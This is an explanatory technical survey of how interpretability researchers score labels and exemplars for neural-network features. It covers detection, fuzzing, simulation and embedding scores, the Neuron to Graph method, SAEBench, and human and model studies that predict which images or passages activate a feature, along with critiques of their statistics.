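The score is the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of these values. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage has a higher value than a randomly chosen non-activating one, so guessing scores about 0.5. Suppose three activating passages have values of 9, 4 and 1, and two non-activating ones have values of 2 and −3. The activating passage has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off between yes and no, and its expected value doesn't depend on the ratio of activating to non-activating passages.

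Surprisal scoring probably favours labels that describe a topic. Telling a model that a passage is about banks makes many of the passage's words more likely, while telling it that the passage contains "the" changes almost nothing because the model already gave that word a high probability. Surprisal scores agree least with those of the other methods, and the researchers think their set-up could be improved.

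Embedding scoring treats the label as a search query. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers measured how similar the label's list is to each passage's list and again computed the AUROC. A model with 400 million parameters did about as well as one with 7 billion, though they did not explore this much.

Embedding scoring can detect what a passage is about but not which word activates the feature. One Gemma feature fires on "plus", and its label mentions logical operators and conjunctions. The simulator located the right words fairly well, giving a simulation score of 0.73. The embedding score was only 0.43, because a sentence about the price of a unit "plus installation" isn't close in meaning to a description of conjunctions. Another feature, whose label is about words that indicate movement or progression,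 had an embedding score of 0.74 and a simulation score of 0.04. Most of its activating sentences did mention motion, but the simulator chose the wrong words in them.

The same paper also has an intervention score, which tests a label against what the feature does to the model's output.

### What the scores cost and how far they agree

The researchers estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each, with each of two models as the simulator. The table includes Bills and colleagues' simulation method, both in one pass and with the model writing out its predictions token by token.

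| Score | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, one pass | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | $18,700 | $219,100 |

Embedding scoring would cost about $50. Prices change quickly, but the cost ratios between methods mostly reflect how much text the simulator has to process. Fuzzing takes about 20,000 input tokens per feature, and token-by-token simulation takes about 500,000.

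The cost gap is arguably wider than the columns show. Claude and Llama 70B gave similar detection and fuzzing scores, so the cheaper Llama is good enough for those. Claude was better at simulation, with a median score of 0.33 against Llama's 0.29 for the same labels, but a closed model like Claude generally has to simulate token by token. A researcher who wants the best simulation therefore pays about 320 times as much as one who runs fuzzing on Llama.

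A score that takes less compute is only useful if it measures something similar to the score it replaces. The researchers scored 800 labels for Gemma features with all five methods and computed the Spearman correlation between each pair of scores. This correlation depends on how the two scores rank the labels, not on their scale.

| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
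| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing and simulation agree well because both depend on picking the right words. Embedding and surprisal also agree well, and both depend on recognising the right kind of passage. Detection is closer to embedding and surprisal but also correlates with fuzzing. Simulation and surprisal have a correlation of 0.15, so a label's rank on one barely predicts its rank on the other. Fuzzing is the natural replacement for simulation when compute is limited, and it also agreed best with human ratings of the labels.

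A typical label for a feature in the larger Gemma SAE scored about 0.75 on both fuzzing and detection, compared with 0.51 for a label from another feature. Human-written labels for 100 of the features scored no higher than the automatic ones.

### Predicting activations from word patterns

A label used as a classifier does not have to be a sentence. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) represent a neuron as a set of word patterns that a computer can match against any text. They built these sets for all 18,432 neurons of a small six-layer language model in about 48 hours on a single graphics processor.

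The method starts from passages that activate the neuron strongly and works in four steps:

1. **Pruning.** It finds the token with the highest activation, deletes everything after it, and then adds back the preceding tokens one at a time until the activation reaches at least half its original value.
2. **Importance.** It replaces each remaining token with a blank and measures how far the activation falls. If $a$ is the activation before and $a'$ the activation after, the token's importance is $1 - a'/a$.
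3. **Variation.** A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests substitutes for the important tokens. The method keeps each new version that still produces at least half of the activation.
4. **Storage.** It saves each result as a path that runs backwards from the activating token, with wildcards in place of the unimportant tokens. At the end of the path, it records how strongly the neuron fired.

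To predict activations on a new text, the program checks every token against the stored activating tokens, without using a language model. When a token matches, the program reads backwards to see whether the preceding tokens fit a path. If they do, it predicts the stored activation, and otherwise it predicts zero. One neuron in the fifth layer responds to text that begins "category: reptiles" and later contains the fragment "idae", as in "Gekkonidae", the family name of geckos. Wildcards let the pattern match when the two parts are different distances apart.

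Foote and colleagues tested the patterns on held-out passages from the 20 that activate each neuron most. They counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation there exceeded half its maximum. They compared the patterns with two simpler rules. One checks whether the token has activated the neuron before, and the other also requires the five preceding tokens to match.

| Method | Precision, recall, F1 in the first layer | Precision, recall, F1 in the last layer |
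|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67, 0.84, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.68, 0.37 |
| Token look-up | 0.45, 0.89, 0.53 | 0.20, 0.81, 0.27 |
| Token and five preceding tokens | 0.97, 0.13, 0.17 | 0.86, 0.26, 0.28 |

Like the label "the", the token look-up finds nearly everything but is often wrong. The rule with five preceding tokens is almost always right when it makes a positive prediction, but it misses most cases. Neuron to Graph has the best F1 in every layer, but in the last layer more than half of its positive predictions are wrong. Neurons in that layer tend to respond to abstract ideas, which can be expressed in more ways than a list of word patterns can cover. The network was also easy to explain because its design encourages each neuron to respond to one thing, and the test left out the neurons' weaker activations.

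*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports separate scores for tokens where the neuron fired and tokens where it didn't. On the silent tokens, F1 was 1.0 in every layer, even in layers where it was below 0.5 on the firing tokens. A rule that always predicts silence would do just as well on the silent tokens, so any score in this section that pools both kinds of token is almost useless.

The word-pattern labels with which Gao and colleagues measured precision came from an improved version of Neuron to Graph.

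### How benchmarks and recent papers use the scores

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard set of eight measures for comparing SAEs, one of which is a form of detection. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, writes a label for each of 1,000 features and then reads the label alongside 14 passages. Ten passages are random, two are those that activate the feature most strongly, and two are sampled in a way that favours strong activations. The score is plain accuracy, and the procedure takes about nine minutes per SAE.

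Because ten of the 14 passages in SAEBench's test are random, a simulator that always answers no scores $10/14 \approx 0.71$. A simulator that finds all four activating passages but also accepts four random ones gets the same score, although its balanced accuracy is 0.8. A score of 0.75 on SAEBench is therefore much less impressive than 0.75 in EleutherAI's tests, where half the passages activate the feature. Comparing SAEs on SAEBench is safer because they are all tested on the same mix of passages. Scores generally rose as SAEs grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, but Karvonen and colleagues note that it has been hard to distinguish SAE designs by scores of this kind.

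Other researchers use detection as a filter. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) counts a passage as activating if the feature is above zero on any token. For an analysis of the words in the labels, it keeps only features with a detection accuracy above 0.7. How strict this threshold is depends on the mix of activating and non-activating passages. A feature for which the simulator always predicts no would pass with SAEBench's mix, but not with equal numbers of each.

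An AUROC avoids the problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), two open models write labels and each tests the other's. The test uses up to 50 passages that activate the feature, drawn from across its activation range, 50 random passages that don't, and up to 50 harder ones that activate a similar feature. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a test closer to simulation. Its simulator sorts 50 documents into bands, from inactive to strongly active, and the score is the Spearman correlation between the predicted and true bands. This recovers some of the information about activation strength that a yes-or-no answer loses, without requiring the simulator to predict a number for every word.

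*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* tested how reliable a single score is by scoring the same features repeatedly under different conditions. It measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, on a scale where 1 means all of it. When only the wording of the label changed, detection reached 0.82 on one model and 0.93 on the other, while fuzzing reached only 0.24 and 0.27. Because fuzzing scores depend so much on phrasing, they are a poor way to judge a single label, even though fuzzing did best in the comparison with human ratings.

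Detection's values fell to 0.18 and 0.07 when the researchers drew a new random set of activating passages. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Low values can also arise if the features' labels all work about equally well. Either way, detection averages over many features were fairly steady, but the rankings of individual features were not.

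None of these scores can show that a label fits one feature and not another. McCann points out that if two features fire on the same test passages and have the same label, any detection score must be the same for both. The label "plural nouns" could therefore score highly for every feature that has it. McCann proposes a discrimination score that compares a feature with its closest neighbours. The simulator sees the label with two passages, one that activates only the feature and one that activates only a neighbour, and should rate the feature as more likely to fire on the first. If "plural nouns" fits both features, the score is about 0.5. With eight neighbours and four pairs each, the test takes roughly 32 times as much compute as detection, and McCann has not yet run it with a language model.

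## How well do people predict a feature from example images?

All the scores in the last two sections test a label, but researchers who study image networks have often tested people who see only example images, with no label.

### Choosing between two photographs

Borowski and colleagues ran their test on GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Each unit they tested was a feature map, which holds the values of one pattern detector at every position in an image. They averaged these values to get one activation per image, then ranked 50,000 photographs by activation for each unit.

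On every trial, a participant saw nine photographs from the bottom of the ranking on one side of the screen and nine from the top on the other. Two new photographs, one from each end of the ranking, appeared in the middle. The participant had to pick the one that also activates the unit strongly and rate their confidence from 1 to 3. Lay participants were told that the top photographs were a computer program's "favorite images". Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time.

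Many researchers at the time preferred synthetic reference images, which a computer makes by starting from noise and repeatedly changing the pixels to raise the unit's activation. They hoped such an image would contain only what the unit responds to. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, illustrate the problem with photographs using the example of a unit that responds to feathers. The photographs that activate it most would probably show birds, and a viewer couldn't tell whether feathers, beaks or the blue sky behind them mattered.

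In Borowski's test, the synthetic images helped less than ordinary photographs. Ten people who knew this type of network judged 45 units under each condition. They were right 92 percent (±2) of the time with photographs as references and 82 percent (±4) with synthetic images. Without references, they did little better than guessing. Their correct answers were also 3.7 seconds faster with photographs.

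Photographs arguably had an unfair advantage, because the two test images were photographs from the same extremes. Borowski and colleagues reply that the aim is to explain how units behave on natural images. This is a good reason to prefer photographs as a guide to a unit's behaviour on other photographs, but someone who thinks the unit detects birds will still usually pick the same test image as someone who knows that it detects feathers.

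A second experiment, with 23 people and a larger set of units, varied how many references the participants saw. With a single strongly activating reference, accuracy was 73 percent for a photograph and about 65 percent for a synthetic image. With nine references from each end of the ranking, accuracy rose to 91 percent for photographs but only to 72 percent for synthetic images. In the first experiment, which used the same nine-and-nine layout, accuracy with synthetic images was 82 percent, so that figure depends a good deal on the units and people sampled. Experts did no better than lay people.

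Units that everyone got right tended to respond to clear object parts or simple shapes. Hard units had very varied reference images or depended on something as small as an eye. The researchers were also "often surprised that participants identified the correct image" and could not explain it. So people can predict a unit's response without having a concept that an outside expert would recognise from the same pictures.

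Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose test images from the extremes of activation to find the best performance people could reach. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) points out that this task is easier than predicting activations on random images.

The weakly activating images make the results harder to interpret. The researchers measured activations before GoogLeNet sets negative values to zero, so the lowest-ranked images push the unit far below zero. An image that merely lacks the unit's pattern would probably rank nearer the middle. Because the next layer never receives the negative values, participants could earn part of their score by learning something about the unit that doesn't affect the rest of the network.

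### Nine networks and harder photographs

In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues used the same task to test whether larger networks are easier to understand. This seemed plausible because a larger network has more room to give each concept its own unit. The team compared nine image networks, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million labelled images, and others on 400 million images with captions.

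The researchers drew about 84 random units from each network, 767 in all, and 30 people judged each unit. More than 1,900 people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They gave more than 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 remained after quality checks excluded people who failed obvious trials or answered implausibly fast.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every network. Most differences between networks were too small to be statistically significant, and people did slightly worse on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, which was then almost ten years old. The networks' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate networks did not have more predictable units. In all seven networks for which the researchers could make synthetic references, people did worse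 with those than with photographs.

The study was designed to detect differences of about 10 points between networks, so it could have missed a smaller effect of network size. But it showed that units did not become much easier to predict as networks grew, at least for the networks of that time.

The researchers then made the test harder for two of the networks. They kept the same references but took less extreme test images, from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell steeply at the 99th percentile, almost to chance with synthetic references, and kept falling as the images became less extreme. Units that people found easy in the original test were not reliably easy in the harder ones.

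The first step is large by rank, although Zimmermann and colleagues describe it as only slightly harder. In the original test, the strongly activating image came from about the top 200 of 1.28 million photographs. At the 99th percentile, about 12,800 photographs activate the unit more strongly. An image in the top 1 percent is still a strong activation by ordinary standards, so if people can't predict the unit's response there, they have learned about only a tiny part of its range from the reference images.

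The researchers considered whether the harder test was unfair, since a unit might respond to one pattern at the top of its range and another below, and the references would then show the wrong pattern. They checked 15 units of GoogLeNet and found that the activations taper off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top. This makes two sharply separate kinds of behaviour less likely, but it doesn't rule out a gradual change. A unit like the one from Section 1 that fires on dog faces and cupcakes could have dogs at the top, cupcakes further down and still a smooth distribution. The steep fall may therefore be due to the units as much as to people's ability to learn from examples.

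Human tests are also expensive. Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the human judges with an automatic measure in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. Others have applied the idea to text, as in Paulo and Belrose's intruder test.

### Finding the answer by elimination

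Some of Borowski's participants mentioned a shortcut. If they could easily see that one test image belonged with the weakly activating references, they could correctly choose the other without knowing what activates the unit.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this shortcut helps. In one example, the weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit isn't a corn detector. An observer can then choose the right test image, although it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common.

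Their control experiment used two networks from the 2023 study, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references but replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs reveal almost nothing about what activates the unit, so people who relied on them should have scored 50 percent. Participants scored 60.0 percent on ResNet-50 (2,480 trials) and 53.6 percent on ViT-B/32 (1,840 trials), both reliably above chance. Borowski's condition without references could not have shown this, because it removed the weakly activating images too.

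The baseline therefore differs between networks, which makes their raw scores hard to compare. The 2023 study reported 83 percent for ResNet-50 and 80 percent for ViT-B/32. When Colin and colleagues subtracted each network's baseline, the ranking reversed, with ResNet-50 at 23 points and ViT-B/32 at about 27.

The reversal depends on how one corrects for the baseline. A network with a higher baseline also has less room to improve, and a common correction divides the gain by the room that was available:

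$$\frac{83-60}{100-60} \approx 0.58 \qquad \frac{80-53.6}{100-53.6} \approx 0.57$$

The two networks are tied by this measure. The original 3-point difference was small, and the baselines have margins of about 2 points each. The control is good evidence that raw two-choice scores can't rank networks, but it doesn't establish that ViT-B/32 is more interpretable.

### Clicking on a feature

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between images with two tasks that people can't solve by eliminating a wrong image. They also tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of single units.

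For each feature, participants saw nine strongly activating photographs, a heatmap for each photograph that marked where the feature fires, and one synthetic image. In the first task, they then clicked the spot on a new photograph where they expected the feature to fire.

The researchers scored each click against a heatmap of the new photograph. They computed the heatmaps with RISE, a method that repeatedly hides random parts of an image and records how the activation changes. Let $p$ be the share of the photograph's pixels that are no hotter than the clicked one, and let $p_\mu$ be the share that are no hotter than the average. The score $s$ is then

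$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The hottest pixel scores 1, the coldest close to 0, and a pixel of average heat 0.5. Suppose 70 percent of the pixels are no hotter than the average. A click on a pixel hotter than 94 percent of the image then scores $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.24/0.3 = 0.9$, and a click on one hotter than 35 percent scores 0.25.

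The formula is meant to give every feature the same chance level of 0.5, whether it fires on a small spot or across the whole image. In an earlier version of the paper, Colin and colleagues wrote that a person who clicks at random can expect a score of 0.5. This is true only if half the pixels are hotter than the average. A random click is equally likely to land at any value of $p$, so its expected score is

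$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1 - p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu$$

This gives 0.4 in the example above. For a feature that fires on a small spot and leaves 90 percent of the pixels below average, it gives 0.3, so the scale gives somewhat lower scores for features with small, focused activations. In the revised paper, 0.5 is just the score for a click on a region of average heat.

However, people don't click at random. In a photograph of a dog, most would click on the dog, and many features that matter for recognising dogs probably fire there. Removing the second image closes off one shortcut, but a participant could still do well with no idea what the feature is. Showing uninformative references before the click, as in the control for the two-choice task, would test this, but Colin and colleagues don't report doing so.

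### Describing a feature in words

In the second task, participants saw the same evidence, wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is CLIP's score for how well a description matches the nine strongly activating photographs, cropped around the place where the feature fires. These scores range from about 0.13 to 0.35, and a description of a different feature scores 0.19 on average. Agreement is how similar different participants' descriptions are, according to a model that compares the meanings of sentences.

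The researchers tested six vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of small patches. Two had learned to classify labelled images. The other four are foundation models, large general-purpose networks that other systems build on. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP learned from images with captions. To choose features, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and used the three features that contributed most to each network's classification of it. They analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. The table gives each network's median score on the three measures and the average confidence. It also gives the click scores for heatmaps drawn with a different method, HSIC.

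| Network | Learned from | Clicks (RISE) | Clicks (HSIC) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labelled images | 0.803 | 0.692 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 0.860 | 0.738 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 0.710 | 0.649 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 0.796 | 0.724 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
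| CLIP | Images and captions | 0.797 | 0.722 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images and captions | 0.714 | 0.578 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

Colin and colleagues conclude that foundation models are less interpretable than a supervised network (one that learned from labelled images) of the same size. All four foundation models score below ViT-B on every measure except confidence. But the comparison rests on ViT-B alone, the only supervised network of that size in the study. ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4 with the other heatmap method. The choice of features may also favour supervised networks, because the study used the features that mattered most for sorting photographs into named categories, which is what supervised networks learn to do.

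The researchers also report that a network's performance on other tasks doesn't predict how interpretable it is. With six networks, a correlation needs a magnitude above about 0.8 to be statistically significant. The correlations with accuracy at classifying images were between −0.48 and −0.60, and those with accuracy at dividing images into regions were between −0.54 and −0.77. None reached the threshold, but all were fairly large, so the study is too small to rule out a trade-off between performance and interpretability.

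The best predictor they found was how concentrated a feature's activations are within an image. Networks whose features fire on small regions had better click scores (a correlation of 0.91) and more plausible descriptions (0.99). This is plausible, since a small region gives people something definite to look at. The 2023 study found no similar pattern among single units when it measured the local contrast of their activations. The two results are compatible because the 2023 study compared units within a network, not different networks. It may also matter that it used single units instead of SAE features.

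The description task is limited as a simulatability test because it involves no prediction. A description gets a good plausibility score if it fits the photographs the participant has just seen, even if it would fail on new ones.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) includes a small survey in which sixteen people described two SAE features of an image network and then predicted, on a scale from 0 to 2, how strongly the features would fire on parts of new images. Most people recognised the themes, "branches" and "water", but their predictions correlated with the true activations at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average. A language model that worked from captions of the image parts reached 0.66 and 0.88. Two features are too few for general conclusions, but the survey shows that people can give a feature a fitting name and still predict its activations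 only moderately well.

### Confidence and accuracy

People's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they have understood a feature. In the 2023 two-choice experiments, confident answers were correct more often than hesitant ones for almost all networks when the reference images were photographs, but for at most two networks when they were synthetic.

In Colin and colleagues' description task, participants' confidence correlated at only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, yet DINOv2 ranked last for clicks and agreement and second to last for plausibility. Participants were also confident in some descriptions that were wrong. Other researchers have treated DINOv2's features as a reference for interpretable features, and Colin and colleagues warn that a network can seem more interpretable than it is.

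## Can examples replace a verbal label?

The people in the image studies worked from examples alone, and language models can do the same with text. How much an observer loses without a label depends on the feature.

### Anthropic's contrastive and sort tests

In August 2024, interpretability researchers at Anthropic described two tests in which Claude reads exemplars and no label. The contrastive test grew out of a common way to look for features. Researchers write two prompts that differ in one concept and pick out the features that fire on only one of them. Often a feature picked out in this way should, by its apparent meaning, have fired on both. The test measures how often this happens. Miller-Lynch, in *Circuit Tracing*, a set of course slides, lists the steps:

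1. A language model writes two sentences that are as alike as possible, except that only one involves a given concept.
2. The researchers record which features fire on one sentence but not on the other.
3. For each of these features, Claude reads passages that activate it, with the activations of the top tokens, followed by the two sentences.
4. Claude picks the sentence that activates the feature.

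The researchers used about 100 concepts, including photosynthesis, survivorship bias, imbalanced parentheses in code and a beached whale. If the concept were the taste of coffee, the sentences might be "She drank her coffee slowly for its bitter taste" and "She drank her coffee slowly for its warmth". A feature for bitterness might fire only on the first, and a feature for warmth only on the second. Both features are valid test items, because the researchers use the concept only to produce the pair and don't tell Claude what it is.

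Guessing gives 50 percent. Anthropic also computes a weighted score. If $c_j$ is 1 for a correct answer on item $j$ and 0 for a wrong one, and $w_j$ is the feature's activation on that item divided by its highest activation in the SAE's training data, then

$$\text{weighted accuracy} = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

If three items have weights of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1 and Claude gets only the first right, its plain accuracy is 33 percent and its weighted accuracy is 75 percent. The weighted score measures how well Claude predicts strong activations, and it can be high even if Claude fails on most of the faint ones.

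In the sort test, Claude reads the strongest examples of two features, then another passage, and decides which feature the passage is more likely to activate. Anthropic had noticed that an SAE contains clusters of features that seem to represent similar concepts but fire in different contexts, and wanted to know whether a reader can tell them apart. The difficulty of the test depends on how the experimenter chooses the pair. Two features drawn at random from an SAE with 260,000 features will rarely be closely related, so Claude may only need to notice that one is about cooking and the other about code. Pairs from the same cluster are a much better test of whether a reader can distinguish related features.

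The researchers already believed that a lower training loss means better features, so they decided which measures to trust by checking whether scores improved as SAEs got larger or trained for longer. Scores on the sort test with random pairs and on the contrastive test both followed the loss, so the researchers used these two tests to compare SAE designs, with the small model Claude 3 Haiku as the observer. The newer designs all beat the standard one, but the tests could not separate the newer ones from each other. Choosing measures this way is reasonable for engineering, but the scores are then not independent evidence that SAEs with a lower loss are easier to understand.

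### Spotting the intruder

Paulo and Belrose put the exemplars and the test item in one list. Their features came from four SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a small open language model with 135 million parameters. For each list, they chose a decile of the feature's activation range at random and took four 32-token activating passages from it. The observer has to find the fifth passage, the intruder, which activates some other feature but not this one.

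Angle brackets mark the tokens on which the feature fires. The intruder passage also has brackets, placed on about the same number of randomly chosen tokens, so the observer can't find it just by looking for a passage without brackets.

The researchers acted as the human observers. They judged 56 features, usually with 10 to 20 items each, and found the intruder 65 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. For the most strongly activating deciles, they were right 78 percent of the time. Their accuracy was above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. These shares are rough, because accuracy over 15 items has a margin of error of about 24 points either way. The average is much more precise, and it supports their claim that people can often tell which passages belong to a feature without a verbal explanation. Observers who hadn't designed the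 test might do worse.

### Correcting for guessing

A score of 65 percent with five options is more impressive than 65 percent with two. To compare them, assume that the observer knows the answer on a fraction $k$ of the items and guesses evenly among $n$ options on the rest. The expected accuracy is then $A = k + (1-k)/n$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k = \frac{A - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

Corrected for chance, the 65 percent accuracy on the intruder test becomes $(0.65 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.56$, and the 78 percent for strong activations becomes 0.73. The roughly 80 percent that people reach when they choose between two photographs becomes 0.60, which is much closer to the intruder test's 0.56 than the raw percentages suggest.

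Observers usually have partial knowledge, though. Someone who can always rule out two of the five passages, and guesses among the other three, is right a third of the time. The formula gives this person a score of 0.17, although they never know the answer. With two options, ruling one out is enough to be right every time. The correction therefore gives more credit for partial knowledge in two-choice tests, which is one reason elimination was such a problem in the image studies.

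The correction also helps in interpreting thresholds. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the intruder test to Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules, and counts a feature as interpretable if the observer finds the intruder at least half the time. With 24 or more items per feature, an observer who guesses would reach this threshold at most about once in a thousand tries. It is therefore a strict test against luck, and the paper calls it deliberately conservative. But it corresponds to $k = 0.375$, so a feature can pass even if the observer has no idea about more than half the items.

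### Weak activations as intruders

Accuracy in the intruder test fell as activations got weaker, by up to 20 points between the strongest decile and the weakest. For the features that were easiest overall, it stayed above 75 percent even in the low deciles.

Paulo and Belrose then changed the test so that all five passages activate the feature, but the intruder comes from a different decile. If a feature has one meaning and is either on or off, passages from all deciles should look alike, and accuracy should stay near chance, 20 percent. If it measures a degree, such as how angry a text is, distant deciles should be easy to tell apart, whether the intruder comes from the higher or the lower one.

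Neither prediction held. With four passages from the top decile and an intruder from the bottom decile, Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder 51 percent of the time. With the deciles swapped, it found the intruder only about 13 percent of the time, worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features cannot be both binary and limited to one meaning.

A score below chance means that the observer was drawn to a wrong answer. One plausible reason is that weakly activating passages vary widely. A passage from the top of the range is a clear case of whatever the feature responds to, so it may look normal among the four weak passages, while one of those looks odd. If so, the rule an observer learns from strong exemplars fails at weaker activations, whether or not anyone puts the rule into words.

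### What the brackets give away

Tests without a label still share some weaknesses of label-based tests. The neuron in Section 2 fires on "together" only when "get" comes before it. In an intruder test, four passages would have brackets around "together", and the intruder might have them around "blue" and "of". An observer could find the intruder without noticing "get". Fuzzing has the same weakness.

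The scores are consistent with this. Across the 56 features, a language model's accuracy on the intruder test correlated at 0.74 with fuzzing scores and 0.59 with detection scores. For human observers, the correlations were 0.69 and 0.50. The intruder test, which uses no label, therefore ranks features much as fuzzing does. Anthropic's contrastive test is less prone to this problem because its two sentences share most of their words.

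### Comparing texts by their embeddings

Paulo and Belrose also tried to do without a reader altogether. Example embedding scoring works like the embedding score in Section 3, with exemplars in place of the label and a small embedding model of 22 million parameters. The test uses a set $E^+$ of $N$ activating passages, a set $E^-$ of $N$ non-activating ones, and two new passages, $q_+$, which activates the feature, and $q_-$, which doesn't. With $\cos$ for the similarity of two lists,

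$$\Delta_+ = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q_+, e) - \sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q_+, e)\right)$$

$$\Delta_- = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{e \in E^-} \cos(q_-, e) - \sum_{e \in E^+} \cos(q_-, e)\right)$$

Each value measures how much closer a new passage is to its own group than to the other. For example, if $q_+$ has an average similarity of 0.42 to the activating passages and 0.30 to the others, then $\Delta_+ = 0.12$, and the embedding model has matched the passage to the correct group. The researchers repeat this with many passages and summarise the results as an AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

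The method was poor at separating passages from different deciles. Most AUROCs were close to 0.5, even for distant deciles, and only comparisons with the top decile did better, at 0.64 to 0.70. The scores had a correlation of just 0.48 with human accuracy on the intruder test. The researchers suspect that the embedding model doesn't interpret the brackets correctly, so it misses the token that matters. The method's main advantage is speed.

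In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) have a language model write new texts with the same semantic properties as a feature's activating passages, then measure how reliably the feature fires on them. This test needs no label either, and it covers a type of error that the intruder test misses. A feature may fire on four passages that obviously belong together and still not fire on many others like them.

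### One observer, five kinds of evidence

None of these tests compares exemplars directly with a label. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for image features in *From Activation to Intervention*, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra as the observer throughout. They trained SAEs on the internal states of two image networks, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, using two bird photo datasets (NABirds and CUB), one car photo dataset, and ImageNet, a general dataset.

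For each combination of network and collection, they drew 1,000 features and made five pairs of held-out photographs for each feature. GPT-5.6-Terra had to pick the photograph in each pair with the higher activation, so guessing gives 50 percent. The two photographs had to be very similar overall, according to the network, but the feature had to fire strongly on one and hardly at all on the other, which makes it harder to choose correctly from general resemblance.

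The evidence took five forms:

- **Text:** one sentence that GPT-5.6-Terra wrote after looking at the top images.
- **Top images:** photographs that activate the feature strongly, with an overlay that shows where.
- **Top images and reconstructions:** the same photographs, plus versions redrawn with the feature turned down and turned up.
- **Top and bottom images:** strongly activating photographs, plus photographs with the lowest activations.
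- **All images:** top images, bottom images and reconstructions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for DINOv3.

| Evidence | NABirds | CUB | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 62.8 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 74.1 |
| Top images | 66.3 | 64.3 | 67.4 | 74.7 |
| Top images and reconstructions | 68.2 | 65.4 | 68.4 | 71.4 |
| Top and bottom images | 73.0 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 76.9 |
| All images | 74.8 | 71.4 | 74.3 | 76.2 |

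Top images beat text by 3.5 to 5.9 points on birds and cars. On ImageNet the difference is 0.6 points, within the margin of error for 5,000 pairs. ImageNet's categories are broad, so its features may more often match something with an ordinary name, in which case one sentence can convey most of what the images show. The features that distinguish one bird species from another are harder to put into words. Corrected for guessing, the NABirds scores are 0.26 for text, 0.33 for top images, and 0.46 for top and bottom images together.

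Adding bottom images helped more than replacing the text with top images did for every collection except cars, where the two gains were about equal. The pattern was the same for SigLIP 2. Bottom images help an observer discard properties that both groups share. If all the birds in both the top and bottom images have long tails, the feature can't be responding to tail length.

Some of this gain may come from finding the answer by elimination, as in the image studies. Gu and colleagues made elimination harder by matching the photographs in each pair, but they did not test bottom images alone or with uninformative top images, so it is unclear how much of the 6.7-point gain on NABirds came from understanding the feature better.

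To make the reconstructions, the researchers scale the feature's activation inside the network's representation of a photograph, and a separate decoder turns the altered representation back into a picture. For one feature, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers, but they could also have been explained by the tail's pose or the bird being in flight. In the reconstructions, turning the feature up made the tail whiter.

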